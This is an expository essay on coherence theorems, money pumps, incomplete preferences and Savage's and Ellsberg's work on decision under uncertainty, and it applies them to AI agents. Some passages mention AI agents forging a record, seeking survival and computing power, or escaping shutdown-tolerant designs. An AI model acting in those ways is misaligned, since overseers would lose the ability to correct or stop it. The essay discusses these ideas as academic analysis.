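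3. An optimal policy that passes through A ends in a final state worth as much as A, and likewise for B. So the final states that it reaches from A and from B also have equal value.
4. These equalities form chains. If X must equal Y and Y must equal Z, then X must equal Z. If the chains connect every final state, all of them must have the same value.

For the converse, suppose the chains leave at least two separate groups of final states. We rank one group above another whenever the policy chose a state in the first over a state in the second. We then give all states in a group the same value, with higher values for higher-ranked groups. The policy is optimal for these values, which are not all equal.

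The proof makes a small error by defining an inconsistency as a direct reversal, such as choosing A over B and elsewhere B over A. Suppose one starting point offers X or Y, another Y or Z, and a third Z or X, and the policy picks X, Y and Z respectively. The policy never reverses a choice between the same two states, yet it can be optimal only if all three have the same value. The second part of the theorem is therefore true only if cycles like this also count as inconsistencies, as the end of the proof assumes.

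We can apply the theorem to the robot by letting it choose based on the step number and its arm's position. Three steps and two positions make six situations with two options each, so there are 64 policies. If the robot wants its arm to be up at the end, it only needs to finish up from both positions at the last step, when it can still correct anything it did earlier. Sixteen policies do this, and another sixteen always finish with the arm down. The other 32, including always twitching and always resting, fit only a robot that doesn't care where its arm finishes.

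Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a policy that always stays where it is, though it could go anywhere. Whichever state it is in counts as the best, so all states must tie. There need not be anything wrong with such an agent. A house sitter who leaves every room as he found it has no consistent preference about how the rooms should look, but he may be doing exactly what the owner wants. An agent that fails the test is not optimizing the final state, which is a defect only if it was supposed to do so.

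### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem involves no uncertainty, which Wentworth and Lorell call the most important sense in which it is a toy. Because it contains no lotteries, it can't be used to determine whether an agent satisfies independence or continuity. The proof also fails if the agent can't observe the whole state of the world, because assigning values to earlier states in this way then no longer makes sense. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, though. If it comes within some small amount of the best result, inconsistent choices between two states show only that their values are close, not that they are equal.

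One reply to the objection that anything maximizes some utility function uses the theorem to argue that a claim of coherence is about utility over some specific thing, such as the state of the world long after the decision. The objection does hold if we can also give value to whatever happens along the way, because we could then make any policy optimal by rewarding each of its steps. The reply includes an analogy to electric fields. We can produce any field by placing charges wherever we like, but only some fields are possible in a region without charges. On this view, choices must similarly follow a pattern only where the agent is working toward something distant and cares about nothing in between.

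Readers of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* found another condition it needs. One imagined a building with two prize rooms, A and B, both reachable from the front door or the side door. A visitor who picks A from the front and B from the side is inconsistent, unless the rooms are equally good. But if each state includes how the visitor got there, "room A, from the front" and "room A, from the side" are different states, and her choices are optimal if she likes walking straight ahead. Another reader put the condition more generally. If every run starts in the same place and no two paths lead to the same final state, any path is the best way to reach its final state. Wentworth accepted that this was technically correct.

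The second reader did not think this mattered much in the real world, where different paths do lead to the same result as far as anyone can measure. Suppose an agent cares only about what a ledger says on January 1, 2050. It could do anything it liked for 25 years and then hack the ledger. If nobody could alter the ledger, caring about its final contents would amount to caring about history. This suggests testing whether an agent cares about what happened or only about the final state by giving it a chance to forge the record.

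### Whether the restriction is an extra assumption

Shah answers such replies by saying that a restriction on outcomes is an added assumption, as Wentworth accepts in the case of resources. Anyone who argues from the VNM theorem that an AI will be dangerous has to show separately that the AI will care about the distant future and not just about its own actions. Shah thinks there are good reasons to expect this, such as people wanting to build AI systems that get things done. But the argument then depends on those reasons, and he wants people to state them.

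One reader of the toy theorem made the related complaint that it assumes most of what coherence theorems are supposed to prove. Such theorems usually derive a utility function from an agent's preferences, whereas Wentworth and Lorell start by assigning values to outcomes. Wentworth replied that an agent that makes and carries out long-term plans has to behave approximately as if it were maximizing a utility function over things far away. The reader was not persuaded, because any behavior can be described as optimizing something distant if the description is contrived enough. The reader also saw a large gap between having long-term plans that involve a resource and doing everything possible to get more of it.

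Shah is right about the logic, and Wentworth is right that the missing assumption is often easy to supply. If a company trains a delivery robot by grading it on how many packages arrive, the robot will probably learn not to drive in circles, and a tester can reasonably use delivered packages as the outcomes. When the two men discussed Shah's argument, they found that they mostly agreed. Shah accepted that coherence theorems have content when we apply them to a particular system and know which resources matter. What he objected to was an abstract argument that starts from nothing except the AI's intelligence. (Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, takes issue with Shah from another direction, arguing that the arguments still give agents a push toward having goals.)

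### Whether the utility function helps with prediction

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepts that every behavior maximizes some utility function but thinks Shah missed something important. He proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected utility maximizer.

The "best" way to predict something can mean the way that takes the least work. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it's usually much easier to ask what we would do in its place if we wanted to win. "Best" can also mean shortest. Suppose we want to send someone a computer program that predicts the twitching robot. We could send one that prints "twitch" over and over, or one that models the whole world, calculates the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks the twitches that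 maximize a function that rewards whatever the robot in fact causes. The second program would be longer and would predict nothing more, so although the robot does maximize that function, knowing this doesn't help us predict it.

This deals with contrived utility functions without ruling out preferences over histories or actions. Fernandez also expects that most systems that are best modeled as maximizers will try to survive and acquire computing power, because we would do the same if we had their goals.

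Shah replied that many of his relatives can best predict a laptop's behavior by imagining that it has a goal, and he asked whether they should worry about their laptops taking over the world. The length of the shortest program doesn't depend on what the observer knows about computers, but does depend on the programming language. Changing the language can change the comparison by up to a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a long record of complicated behavior but could decide the result for a record of three twitches.

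Fernandez's proposal also doesn't establish whether an agent satisfies the VNM axioms. The best way to predict a chess program may be to assume that it wants to win, even if it would violate independence when choosing between gambles. Fernandez allows for this by saying that something like preferences and a reasonably accurate model of the world may be enough. Another reader pointed out that finding the best model of a system requires working out a lot of its behavior, and that someone who has done so could probably check directly whether it would deceive people.

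### Which differences should count

Philosophers discussed the same problem before anyone applied it to AI. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences violate transitivity, but Maurice can explain them. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks staying at home would be cowardly if the alternative were mountaineering, though not if it were Rome.

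If we split "staying at home" into a cowardly and a non-cowardly version, the cycle disappears. Maurice most prefers staying at home without cowardice, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home as a coward. He never has to choose between the two versions of staying at home, because which one he gets depends on what else is on offer.

Broome saw that this maneuver could excuse any cycle of preferences, so that transitivity would forbid nothing. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) gives the example of Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return on his money. Herb picks Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat, because he hates some of them when he sees them beside certain others. His preferences look plainly irrational, but he could remove the cycle by saying that "Fiat when the alternative is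 Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes.

Broome proposed treating two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He called such a difference a justifier. If turning down the mountains really is cowardly, Maurice has a justifier. Herb seems to have none, because he cares only about returns and a Fiat share earns the same whatever the alternative.

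Applying Broome's principle requires deciding what makes a preference rational. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in holding that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, never a single preference on its own. For them the axioms were supposed to be a purely formal test, but Broome's principle adds a judgment about what is worth caring about. Broome accepted this and took it as an argument against the Humean view.

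Filipović doubts that anyone can make the judgment reliably. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly watching it after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly justifies splitting the outcome, we would need to know whether the feeling makes staying at home worse. That depends on whether Maurice can reasonably treat the two versions of staying at home as different, which was the original question. And if feeling silly counts, it's hard to see why Herb's hatred shouldn't. Filipović suggests keeping the original outcomes and accepting that requirements such as transitivity apply in some areas of life and not in others. Transitivity could then apply to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's vacation choices.

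In *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, Mamou (2020) defends the Humean view by denying that decision theory has to solve the problem. The theory assumes that the description of a choice already includes everything that matters to the agent, so it cannot be used to judge that description. This protects the axioms from Broome's criticism, but anyone testing whether an agent satisfies them must still work out what matters to the agent. We can ask Maurice, but if we ask only after pointing out the cycle in his preferences, he has a strong incentive to come up with a difference between the options that removes it.

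### Checking a claim of coherence

Someone who wants to check whether an agent satisfies the axioms should therefore settle the outcomes before watching it. For the factory's robot, the check could go like this:

1. Name the outcomes and say why they include what they do. The manager chooses the final position of the arm, because the gate has to be open at the end of the shift.
2. Name at least one outcome that the agent is supposed to strictly prefer to another. An agent that is indifferent between everything can't fail. Here, the robot is supposed to prefer up to down.
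3. Say what behavior would violate the axioms, given those outcomes and that preference. If the robot raises its arm from down at the last step but lowers it from up, it has chosen both ways between the same two outcomes.
4. Create the situations in which the violation could happen. One run is not enough, so the manager starts the last step from both positions.
5. If the agent fails, don't add details to the outcomes just to rescue it. If there is an independent reason to think that the agent cares about the route, make that a new claim and test it separately.

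A claim that an agent maximizes a utility function should be rejected if the person making it can't describe any possible action or ranking of lotteries by the agent that would violate the axioms. If nothing could violate them, then, as Fernandez notes, every object in the universe maximizes a utility function, including bottle caps.

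## Testing preferences by exploitation: money pumps, dominated choices and completeness

A tester who has specified an agent's possible outcomes can offer the agent trades and see whether it pays for something it could have kept for free. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than what it could have kept.

Suppose the purchasing agent prefers a job that finishes tonight (T) to one that finishes tomorrow (M), M to never (N), and N to T. It holds a reservation for T and would rather keep a cent than lose one. A broker charges one cent for each of these swaps:

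1. The agent gives up T for N, because it prefers N to T.
2. It gives up N for M, because it prefers M to N.
3. It gives up M for T, because it prefers T to M.

The agent now holds the reservation it started with and is three cents poorer, and the broker can begin again.

Preferences that look sensible one at a time can form a cycle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she wants less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three lumps to one.

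### What an agent with a cycle will pay for

Cyclic preferences alone don't guarantee the broker a profit. The agent has to trade whenever it prefers what the broker offers, without looking ahead or considering what it has already turned down. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out that such an agent implicitly treats every choice as its last. The agent also has to be willing to pay a cent for each trade. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would still prefer it if it came with some small loss.

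He also requires the agent to know all the offers in advance, since losing money to a better-informed trader needn't be irrational. But an agent that knows the offers can avoid the loss by planning ahead. Suppose only the last swap costs a cent. The agent can predict that if it ever held M, it would pay the cent for T. Taking M would therefore leave it with T and a cent less, and it would rather keep N. So it swaps T for N, then stops and pays nothing.

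Gustafsson gets around this by changing the offers. The agent again starts with T. The broker makes the following offers in order, and stops as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Pay a cent and keep T.
2. Swap T for M, for free.
3. Swap T for N, for free.

If the agent reached the offer of N, it would accept, because it prefers N to T. It would therefore accept the earlier offer of M, since refusing would lead to N, which it likes less than M. So the agent will end up with M unless it pays the cent, and it pays because it prefers T with a cent less to M. It could have kept both T and the cent by refusing every offer, but it correctly predicts that it wouldn't. If the agent's preferences remain cyclic despite small changes in money, the broker can use a longer version of the scheme to take more than $1,000,000.

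The agent could avoid exploitation by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that. Gustafsson rules this out with a principle about choice over time that he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. The agent could also claim that T after a refusal is a different outcome from T. Gustafsson answers, much as Broome would, that it isn't rational to care about this difference.

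We first establish each of the three preferences separately, in a choice that the agent knows to be its last. We then tell the agent the whole schedule of offers before making any of them, and compare what it ends up with to what it would have had by refusing every offer. A loss counts against the agent's preferences only if the agent understood the schedule, cared about what it paid, and didn't change its mind along the way.

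Gustafsson argues that cyclic preferences are irrational even if the agent never meets a broker who would exploit them, because he thinks an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on luck. But the likelihood of exploitation matters for predicting what AI agents will be like. If nobody ever offers an agent the trades that would exploit its cyclic preferences, training may never remove them.

### Gaps between options

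An agent without cyclic preferences can still violate completeness by finding two options incomparable. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern as finding it "very dubious" whether it was appropriate to treat this postulate as valid. Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms and doubted that rationality demands it.

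Completeness is less demanding than it sounds, because the agent doesn't need a stored opinion about every pair of options. Gustafsson compares such an agent to a calculator, which stores hardly any sums but can work out each one on demand. However, an agent could lack a procedure for some comparisons.

Suppose the company tells the purchasing agent to buy for both payroll and the laboratory, but doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. Only one of their jobs can run tonight. Let A be the outcome in which payroll's job runs, and B the outcome in which the laboratory's does. A-minus is A with a dollar less in the budget. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between A and B or between A-minus and B. If it were indifferent between A and B, it would prefer B to A-minus. Because it doesn't, it has a preferential gap between A and B.

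A single choice doesn't reveal a gap, since an agent with a gap will still pick something, perhaps at random. The tester has to offer A or B many times, and then A-minus or B many times. An agent that was indifferent between A and B should now pick B almost every time, while an agent with a gap may continue to pick either.

A broker can try to exploit the gap by offering B in exchange for A, and then A-minus for B. The agent has no preference against either swap. If it makes both, it ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A, so it has followed a dominated strategy.

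But the agent's preferences didn't require it to make the swaps. Gustafsson calls this a non-forcing money pump and admits it's a poor way to make money, because the agent might stop at B. The broker would then have traded B for A and gained nothing.

### Whether any theorem requires completeness

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that this loophole undermines a well-known argument about advanced AI. Its first premise is the claim that Wentworth makes about theorems such as Savage's: an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. Advanced agents won't do that, so they will be expected utility maximizers. Thornley went through the theorems that people cite for the first premise and concluded that none of them supports it:

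- Dominated strategies don't appear in the VNM theorem, Savage's theorem or a similar one by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey.
- Dutch book arguments and Cox's theorem concern degrees of belief and place no constraint on preferences.
- The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley also proposed a rule that would protect an agent with gaps in its preferences. Under this rule, the agent never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. A purchasing agent that follows the rule can't end up with A-minus. If it swaps A for B, it has turned down A, so it refuses A-minus and keeps B. If it refuses to swap, it keeps A.

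Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers and it looks ahead. The rule could do so only by forbidding one option and leaving the agent with one it liked even less. By transitivity, both would be worse than the option the agent had turned down. An agent that looked ahead wouldn't have turned that option down to get them.

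The rule doesn't help an agent whose preferences form a cycle. After the agent swaps T for N, the rule forbids it to accept M, because it has turned down T and prefers T to M. The agent then has to keep N, although it prefers M to N.

Several commenters objected that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow. One of them took a looser definition from Yudkowsky, under which the theorem only has to show that avoiding some kind of self-defeating behavior gives an agent some orderly property. Another commenter proved a small theorem of this kind. It concerns an agent that has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any possible world to any other, and that never loses money overall on a round trip. If the agent would pay to move from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first.

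Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it only rules out cycles and doesn't show that the agent maximizes expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness, as the commenter acknowledged, because the agent has a price for every move. The commenter agreed that no theorem fits Thornley's definition, but the two still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or just left an assumption unstated. Either way, someone judging an agent needs evidence that its preferences are complete.

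Gustafsson relies on completeness in his arguments for transitivity and for the version of independence that the VNM theorem needs. He doesn't need it to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, even when the agent is indifferent at some steps of the cycle, or to argue for a weak version of independence. Those arguments therefore also apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

### A pump that forces the agent to pay

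Gustafsson doesn't rest his case for completeness on the non-forcing pump. In a more elaborate scheme, the agent starts with A, and the broker again makes offers in order until the agent accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Pay $2 and keep A.
3. Swap A for B, for free.
4. Swap A for B and pay $1.

Suppose the agent has no preference between payroll's job and the laboratory's, even with a dollar or two taken off either. It reasons backward from the last offer:

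- If the broker offers B for A and a dollar, the agent might accept or refuse, because it prefers neither result.
- If the broker offers B for free, refusing could therefore lead to B with $1 less, and couldn't lead to anything that the agent prefers to B. As a precaution, it accepts.
- When the broker asks for $2, the agent is therefore choosing between A with $2 less and B. It might choose either.
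- When the broker asks for $1, refusing could therefore lead to A with $2 less, and couldn't lead to anything that the agent prefers to A with $1 less. As a precaution, it pays.

The agent has paid a dollar for something it could have kept for free. The scheme works because the agent looks ahead and avoids any offer after which it might choose badly.

One critic found this precaution unintuitive, because the agent can keep A throughout. Under Thornley's rule, an agent that has refused to pay $1 will also refuse to pay $2, and an agent that has refused B for free will refuse to pay a dollar for it. The agent can foresee that it will end up with A or B, so it has no reason to pay the broker to go away.

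Gustafsson replies that such a rule lets sunk costs affect the agent's choices. Once the agent has given up A for B, it can't get A back. If it has no preference between B and A-minus, he asks why the lost chance of A should decide between them. He grants that his argument would fail if it were irrational for an agent to depart from a tie-breaking rule it was certain to follow. He answers that objection as part of his case against sticking to earlier plans. He lists ten premises for this argument and six for the argument against cycles.

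The scheme shows that an agent with preferential gaps can lose money if it ignores the options it has already turned down. The agent can avoid the loss either by closing the gaps or by taking those options into account. Ignoring sunk costs is good advice for someone who keeps repairing a worthless car, because considering the past repairs leads her to spend more. In the broker's scheme, remembering past refusals saves the agent money without making it act against any preference. A developer could easily give a purchasing agent such a memory, so the scheme is weak evidence that real agents will have complete preferences.

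### Gaining by contract

Wentworth once saw nothing wrong with incomplete preferences, but Soares changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better, as judged by those preferences, if it commits to filling the gaps. They model the agent as two people, David and John, who share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both prefer the new one.

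| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each of these. So as a pair they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two.

Suppose John and David know that half the time they will get mushroom and a chance to swap it for anchovy, and half the time they will get anchovy and a chance to swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the swap to anchovy and David vetoes the swap to pepperoni, so they end up with mushroom or anchovy, each with probability one half. This gives David an expected utility of 2 and John 1.5. If they sign a contract to give up both vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni instead, which raises David's expected utility to 2.5 and John's to 2.

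The contract has to be different if the offers aren't balanced. Suppose the pair start with mushroom a quarter of the time and anchovy the rest. If both gave up their vetoes completely, David would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. But David can agree to a random draw that removes his veto with probability one third. Swaps to anchovy and to pepperoni then each happen a quarter of the time, so the chance of ending with anchovy stays the same. A probability of one quarter moves from mushroom to pepperoni, and both gain 0.25.

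Wentworth and Lorell argue that an improvement like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. If no three options are related in this way, a utility function can already describe the preferences. They conclude that agents with gaps have an incentive to commit to more complete preferences. If so, this is a problem for proposals to make AI systems accept shutdown by giving them incomplete preferences.

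They also describe several weaknesses of their argument. David and John look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They might value a pizza for what they could later exchange it for, and they might disagree about which offers are likely. One reader added that the argument needs reversible trades and repeated opportunities. If David and John would each refuse to give up his own life for the other's, there may be no later trade that could compensate the one who dies.

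In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that it considers only shortsighted vetoes. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent rejects a series of trades if another available series is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one, and otherwise chooses freely. If the pair know that they can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, the rule requires them to make the first trade, and they don't need a contract to do so. If they are too shortsighted to notice the opportunity, they won't feel any pressure to change their preferences.

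Wentworth answered that agents who look ahead may still not know which trades they will be offered. Thornley replied that such agents can treat the uncertain future trades as a lottery and apply the rule to that lottery.

This reply seems to keep the pair from losing, but it also brings the two sides closer together. Suppose again that David and John are equally likely to get either pizza, and that they plan before they know which. The Caprice Rule forbids them to veto both swaps, because accepting both is better for each of them. They may accept both swaps, only the swap to anchovy, or only the swap to pepperoni. Each of these plans matches what some complete ranking of the three pizzas would have led them to do. The two sides then disagree about whether an agent that settles on a plan has thereby filled the gaps in its preferences.

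### What planning does to the gaps

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, took up this question after proving that gaps in an agent's preferences needn't make it vulnerable. The proofs assume that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, and that the agent follows a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, the agent considers at each choice the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences. It may then follow any of these that it didn't previously rank strictly below another of them.

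When the agent knows what each choice will lead to, it never follows a plan if it strictly prefers another available one. Petersen extends the result to uncertainty. An agent that reconsiders its plans as it goes never departs from what it judged acceptable at the start, as long as the probability of each event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. That probability can depend on the agent's plans if, for example, somebody predicts what it will do and arranges the offers accordingly. The result still holds in such cases if the agent reasons backward from predictions of its own later choices.

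These results don't contradict Gustafsson's argument that completeness is a requirement of rationality, because Petersen's rule allows plans that the agent could have followed earlier to affect what it does now, which Decision-Tree Separability forbids. An agent that follows the rule can still have bad luck. It can lose a gamble that was worth taking, or learn too late about a better offer, but so can an agent with complete preferences.

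Petersen uses "trammelling" for the worry that an agent following such a rule will come to behave as if its preferences were complete. For agents that know what they may face, Petersen replies that the option an agent takes need not be the only one it was willing to take. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule stands between hay and water and can't compare them. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set out for the water.

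Petersen proves a limit on trammelling for agents that discover new options along the way, under some conditions that include the absence of chance events. If the options fall into groups, so that the agent can compare any two within a group and none across groups, there will always be at least as many options among which it chooses arbitrarily as there are groups. The purchasing agent's options form two groups, results for payroll and results for the laboratory. However many offers it receives, it can remain free to choose between the best result for payroll and the best for the laboratory.

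A critic replied that this only moves the trammelling to the beginning. The agent picks a plan when it starts, then acts as though its preferences were complete. If we want it to remain open to either of two results, it doesn't help much that it was open to both beforehand.

The critic has a point about what people may want from such an agent, but Petersen is right that a single run doesn't show that an agent's preferences are complete. The mule looks just like one that prefers hay. To tell them apart, we would have to put the mule back at the start many times, then make the bale of hay slightly smaller and see whether it still sometimes chooses each option.

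### Lotteries over options that the agent can't compare

An agent that abandons completeness may also have to reconsider independence. Lederman imagines a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. She doesn't prefer either keeping what she has or trading two oranges for four apples, and she isn't indifferent between them. The same is true of keeping what she has or trading two apples for four oranges.

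Suppose someone offers her a lottery with an even chance of each trade. On average she would gain one apple and one orange, which she would certainly accept as a gift. Theories that represent a person with gaps in their preferences by a set of utility functions commonly value lotteries by their averages, so they can imply that she prefers the lottery to what she has. But she doesn't prefer either possible result to what she has, and, as Lederman points out, she will end up with only one of those results.

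Lederman therefore proposes Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Reasonable theories for complete preferences already satisfy this principle. He proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence if an agent has preference gaps like the consumer's over a rich enough range of outcomes. He keeps Negative Dominance, gives up independence and shows that the resulting theory is consistent.

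Someone who says that an agent meets every VNM axiom except completeness should therefore say how the agent treats lotteries like the consumer's. If the agent accepts them because of their averages, it prefers a lottery to what it has, even though it prefers none of the lottery's possible outcomes to what it has.

### Paying any price to reduce a risk

Of the four axioms, continuity gets the least support from money pumps. Gustafsson finds only an argument for it that is "almost" a money pump. A common way to violate continuity is to have lexical preferences. Suppose, for example, that the purchasing agent always prefers the lottery with the lower chance of N and considers the chance of T only to break ties. No chance of T can then make up for a higher chance of N, so the agent violates continuity, but it satisfies the other three axioms.

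If money also matters to this agent only as a tiebreaker, a broker can charge it its whole budget to reduce the chance of N from one in a billion to one in two billion. That is a good purchase by the agent's own preferences, though the company might fire it for making the trade. The broker can't then return the agent to the original chance of N with less money, because the agent would refuse any trade that raised the chance. Looking ahead wouldn't make the agent exploitable either. Because it satisfies independence, the plan it judges best at the start remains best at each later choice.

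### Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes

The VNM theorem covers lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, and Gustafsson defends expected utility theory only for these. For such lotteries, the axioms allow utilities to grow without limit. For example, a company's utility could rise by the same amount with every job it completes.

Let S be a lottery that completes 2 jobs with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected number of jobs, so the total is infinite and the usual formula gives no finite value for S. We can still compare S with other lotteries if the agent satisfies two dominance principles:

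- *Better prizes*: if two lotteries have the same odds and every prize in one is at least as good as the matching prize in the other, the agent likes it at least as much. If every prize is better, the agent prefers it.
- *Better than every result*: if the agent prefers one lottery to every result that another, independent lottery could give, it prefers the one lottery to the other.

These principles seem as harmless as the ones that forbid paying for nothing, but an agent that values every job equally can't satisfy both:

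1. Suppose we replace every prize in S after the tenth with no jobs. The expected number of jobs is now 10, so the agent prefers this finite lottery to 9 jobs for certain. S is at least as good, so the agent also prefers S to 9 jobs. By keeping more of the prizes, we can show that it prefers S to any fixed number of jobs.
2. Let S-minus be an independent lottery with the same odds, in which each prize is one job smaller. By the same reasoning, the agent prefers S-minus to any fixed number of jobs.
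3. Whatever number of jobs S turned out to give, the agent would rather have S-minus. So it prefers S-minus to S.
4. Every prize in S is better than the matching prize in S-minus. So it prefers S to S-minus.

A broker could exploit this by waiting until S has given its result and then offering S-minus in exchange. The agent would always accept, so it would start with S and predictably end up with S-minus.

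The argument fails if there is an upper limit to how much the agent can value any number of jobs, because S then has a finite expected utility and some of its prizes are better than S itself. A similar argument with losses in place of gains shows that the agent also needs a lower limit. The VNM axioms require neither limit, so avoiding exploitation can demand more than the axioms do of an agent that faces infinite lotteries. It can also demand less, because an agent that remembers what it has turned down can leave payroll and the laboratory unranked without ever paying a broker for what it could have kept.

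## Checking beliefs when the probabilities are not given

When the purchasing agent decides whether to wait for a cheap server, it has to estimate the chance that one will be available tonight. The VNM axioms don't constrain that estimate, so to check the agent's beliefs, a tester needs requirements that apply to choices without stated probabilities.

### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage's theorem, from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), provides such requirements. It replaces lotteries with acts, which are functions that assign an outcome to every state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes states as features of the world that the agent is uncertain about and can't control. For the purchasing agent, the two states might be that a cheap server is free tonight and that none is. The act of waiting for a cheap server yields T (tonight) in the first state and N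 (never) in the second. Paying for a guaranteed slot tomorrow yields M in both.

Savage proved that an agent whose preferences over acts satisfy his axioms ranks acts by expected utility, and that its preferences determine a single set of probabilities for the states as well as utilities for the outcomes. We can find the probabilities by offering bets. Suppose the agent must choose between getting $10 if a server is free tonight and getting $10 if none is. If it picks the first, it presumably thinks a free server is more likely than not. If it is indifferent between the first bet and a spinner with a 0.7 chance of paying $10, its probability for a free server is 0.7.

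Savage motivated his axioms with the sure-thing principle. He imagined a businessman deciding whether to buy property just before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage left this principle informal and used it to support two exact axioms. Let fEh be the act that gives what f gives if event E happens, and what h gives otherwise.

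- *P2*: for all acts f, g, h and h′, and every event E, fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≽ gEh′.
- *P3*: for all outcomes x and y, every act h, and every event E that the agent doesn't dismiss as impossible, x ≽ y if and only if xEh ≽ yEh.

P2 resembles the independence axiom. If two acts give the same result when E doesn't happen, that shared result shouldn't affect which act the agent prefers. P3 requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state. Neither axiom implies the other, but Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, for complete and transitive preferences, each is equivalent to a version of the businessman's reasoning.

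P3 constrains only how an agent ranks outcomes, which isn't enough to infer its probabilities from its bets. Suppose the company needs cash most on nights when no cheap server is available, so the agent values any prize twice as much in that state. If it thinks the two states are equally likely, it will bet exactly like an agent that values money equally in both states and thinks the probability that a cheap server is available is one third. The first agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms, but the theorem assigns it a probability of one third when its actual probability is one half. A tester should therefore choose prizes that the agent values equally whether or not the event happens.

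Meacham and Weisberg argue more generally in *Rejecting Representationalism* that representation theorems can't establish what degrees of belief are or justify maximizing expected utility. Savage's theorem also requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including one where the job finishes tonight exactly when there is no server to run it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some philosophers consider these nonsensical acts the main problem with the theorem.

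### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that many people make and that no single set of probabilities can explain. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each bet pays $1 on the colors listed and nothing otherwise:

| Bet | Winning colors |
|---|---|
| I | Red |
| II | Blue |
| III | Red or yellow |
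| IV | Blue or yellow |

Many people prefer I to II because they know the chance of red but not of blue. They also prefer IV to III because they know that blue and yellow together have a two-thirds chance. If they maximize expected utility, the first preference means they believe red is more likely than blue, and the second means they believe the opposite.

These preferences violate P2. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow. Changing that payoff to $1 in both gives III and IV, so P2 requires anyone who prefers I to II to prefer III to IV. But the same people could satisfy all four VNM axioms whenever they are told the odds.

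Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that the mistake is to demand a single probability for blue. They represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. Every member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3. If the agent values each bet by the lowest probability of winning that any member gives it, bet I is worth 1/3 and bet II is worth 0, while bet IV is worth 2/3 and bet III is worth 1/3. The agent therefore chooses I over II and IV over III, as Ellsberg described.

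They also argue that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses might give heads a probability of 1/2, and so might someone who knows nothing about the coin. One response is that the first person's probability will change less after the next toss, so exact probabilities do reflect the difference in evidence. But this doesn't explain why anyone should prefer to bet on the familiar coin. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) argues more generally that representing the amount of evidence within standard probability theory makes no difference to choice.

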